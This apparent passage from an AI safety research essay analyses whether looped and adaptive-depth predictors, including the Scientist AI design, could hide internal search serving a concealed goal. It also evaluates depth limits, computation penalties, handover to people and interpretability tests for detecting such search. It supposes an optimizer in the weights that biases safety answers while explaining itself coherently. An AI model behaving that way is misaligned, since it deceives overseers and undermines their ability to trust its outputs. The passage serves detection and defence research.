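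Mishra and colleagues found that the depth at which tokens exited Ouro hardly varied with difficulty. Nearly all tokens exited after two or three loops, and most exited at the same depth as the token before. They attribute this to applying the penalty to each token separately, which favours the same distribution of exit depths for every token. They propose applying it to the average distribution over a batch, so that easy tokens can exit after one loop and hard ones can use all four. This makes better use of computation but does little to restrain search, because under a uniform prior a quarter of the tokens can still use all four loops, and training will favour those where the extra loops lower the loss most.

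Ouro's released code also runs the remaining loops after a token exits, because later tokens may need the stored results. A penalty based on the exit loop would miss much of the computation, and later tokens could still use the results of the loops after the exit. Mishra and colleagues instead let later tokens reuse the results from the exit loop, so a token's computation stops when it exits. This reduced computation and memory by up to 30 per cent while keeping full-depth performance.

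### Limiting depth

Unlike a penalty per step, a limit on the number of layers rules out long serial searches, in which each choice of what to examine depends on earlier results. Chess programs search this way, and they save a lot of work by abandoning a line once they have found a better one.

A wide network can avoid the depth limit by examining many lines at once. With 30 legal moves in each position, a move and a reply can be combined in 900 ways. A network could evaluate all 900 in parallel, find the best reply to each move in five rounds of pairwise comparison, and then the best move in five more. Looking six half-moves ahead would take only 30 rounds of comparison but 729 million evaluations, so width limits exhaustive search long before depth does. Shallow look-ahead can fit within current depth limits, and Cruz's work on chess networks suggests that a single pass can use information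 about moves well into the future.

Training can also do the search in advance and store the results as rules that are quick to apply. The finished network then runs no search, but its rules may still reflect the criterion the original search used.

A depth limit does little to prevent search if the network can write down intermediate results and read them back. The 2019 paper lists such memory among the features that make learned optimisers more likely. Bengio and colleagues' 2025 design keeps no memory between questions, but they acknowledge that feeding the system's outputs and new observations into its next question could turn it into an agent.

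The limit also has to apply during training. Mishra and colleagues ran Nanbeige-4.2-3B, a looped model designed for two loops, with only one. Its text became degenerate and its scores fell to zero, so cutting it short didn't produce a useful hedge. Ouro, which was trained to make predictions after every loop, degraded less. Its 1.4-billion-parameter model averaged 64.2 per cent on four text-generation benchmarks with four loops, 60.5 per cent with three and only 35.8 per cent with two. These scores don't show whether the third or fourth loop performs any search.

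### Relying on scarcity

Bengio and colleagues' 2025 argument relies on limited computation, without adding an explicit penalty for using it. They give two reasons why a theory with a hidden agenda should have a lower posterior probability than one without. First, the agenda makes the theory longer, and ten extra bits reduce its prior probability by a factor of 1,024. Second, planning uses computation that the network needs for prediction, so the theory fits the data less well. An extra loss of 0.0001 bits on each of a million observations would total 100 bits, reducing the posterior by another factor of 2¹⁰⁰.

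The same arithmetic favours search that improves prediction. If a search takes ten extra bits to describe and saves 0.0001 bits on each of a million observations, it saves 100 bits in total. The theory that includes it then becomes 2⁹⁰ times as probable as an otherwise equal theory without it.

Once a predictor has learned to search because searching improves its predictions, limited capacity does less to prevent it from using that search for a hidden goal. Pursuing the goal would then require only a second criterion for ranking the candidates, which may take far less capacity than a whole planner.

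The argument about longer theories also doesn't apply to a search in the inference network's weights, because that search isn't part of any theory in the world model. Only the competition for capacity counts against such a search. According to the 2026 paper, an optimizer in the weights might give coherent explanations while biasing the answers to safety questions, and some internal representations may never appear in the Explainer's statements. The paper's main protection is the claim that coordinated errors are rare, and that claim doesn't rely on a shortage of computation.

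Competition for capacity weakens as networks grow. Using the earlier illustrative figures, a useless planner with a million parameters would add about 0.00007 bits of loss per prediction in a billion-parameter network, but only 0.00000004 in a trillion-parameter one. Theories that take a lot of computation to use also face a smaller penalty in larger networks.

This creates a tension in the 2025 design, which calls for as large a network as its developers can afford. If the network computes the exact posterior, a hidden goal cannot change any of its answers. The concern is that some networks will be large enough to include a planner using almost none of their capacity, but not yet accurate enough for that protection to apply.

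### Using the hedge as a signal

Adaptive networks usually keep computing internally when they are uncertain. The method in *Learning to Ponder* (2025), for example, keeps adjusting a model's internal state until the model is confident enough or its budget runs out. Developers could discourage internal search by having a predictor that is still unsure after a few steps stop and either abstain or pass the question to a person or a visible reasoning step.

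Suppose a visible step can reach the same 0.08-bit loss in the chess example, and handing over a question adds a penalty of 0.10 bits, for a total of 0.18 bits. Looking one or two moves ahead internally is then worse whatever the penalty per step, and the full internal search is worse when that penalty exceeds 0.0025 bits. Without the handover, hedging won only when the penalty per step reached 0.04 bits, which is 16 times as high.

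Training must still penalize internal search, which would otherwise beat hedging by 0.10 bits, the size of the handover penalty. Training must also score only the final answer. If it also scores the network's first answer with log loss, internal search still reduces that part of the loss by 0.80 bits.

The network probably has to do some work before it can tell whether to hand over a question. *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026) reports that a gate performed poorly when it chose the exit before the first loop, but one that predicted the exit one loop ahead almost matched the original. Adaptive exits were also more accurate than fixed depth at every average number of loops, which gives developers a practical reason to let hard questions continue inside the network.

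A wide hedge can also be a false alarm when the outcome depends on chance, though not when the question is about the posterior. The opposite failure is a confident wrong answer, which produces no signal.

In Scientist AI, the Explainer's statements are the visible step, and the Predictor still judges them internally. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues suggested training the Explainer to find short explanations that reduce uncertainty about the answer. But the Explainer would choose its statements using its own weights, so readers would see the ones it proposed but not any it considered and left out.

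### Testing for search behind a hedge

A 50 per cent answer doesn't show whether the network searched and failed or never searched. Researchers can investigate this by varying how long the network computes. In a looped model, they can read the prediction after every loop, regardless of when the halting gate would have stopped. Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, call these readings forced exits. They used the method on small networks with up to six loops, which had to solve sums modulo 23 with up to ten operations.

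Popescu and colleagues trained some of these networks by giving each loop's loss a fixed weight. A simple rule that stopped once the prediction was confident often did as well as a learned halting gate, or better. They found that learned gates did poorly mainly because training them jointly with the network changed what the loops computed. Testing a network that has a halting gate for search therefore may not show what the network would have learned without the gate.

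If a hedge turns into a correct, confident answer after extra loops, the network probably hadn't finished computing. NeuroSAT's sudden switches to "satisfiable" are an example. But a sum with more operations can also need more loops without involving any search, so improvement with depth doesn't prove that the network is searching. If the prediction stays at 50 per cent at every depth tested, the network may not be searching, or its search may need more loops.

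In an ordinary transformer, researchers can apply the output layer to activations from earlier layers, a method known as the logit lens. They might find that one answer is more probable at an early layer and another at a later layer, before the network ends at 50 per cent. A search that compares candidates could produce this pattern, but so could competing quick rules. A probability of 50 per cent at every layer wouldn't rule out search, because the network may store its candidates in a form that the output layer can't decode. Selsam and colleagues needed a separate method to recover NeuroSAT's solutions from its activations.

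Another test is to give the network a possible factor along with the large number it has to factor. If its confidence rises for a correct factor but not for a wrong one, it can check factors but may be unable to find them. If its confidence rises for both, it may be using the hint without checking it. Researchers would still need to intervene on its activations, as Jenner and colleagues did with chess, to find out whether it generates possible factors itself.

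Matched questions can give evidence of whether a predictor searches, without access to its activations. Researchers could collect chess positions with the same piece count but forced wins of different lengths, and compare them with similar positions that have no forced win. A predictor that only counts pieces would give them all about the same probability of a win. One that looks two moves ahead would be confident about the shortest wins and hedge on the rest. A sharp drop in confidence at a particular length would suggest a search with limited reach, although memorised patterns could cause a similar drop. Similar probabilities across all the positions would be harder to interpret, because a chess network can contain look-ahead that its final prediction overrides.
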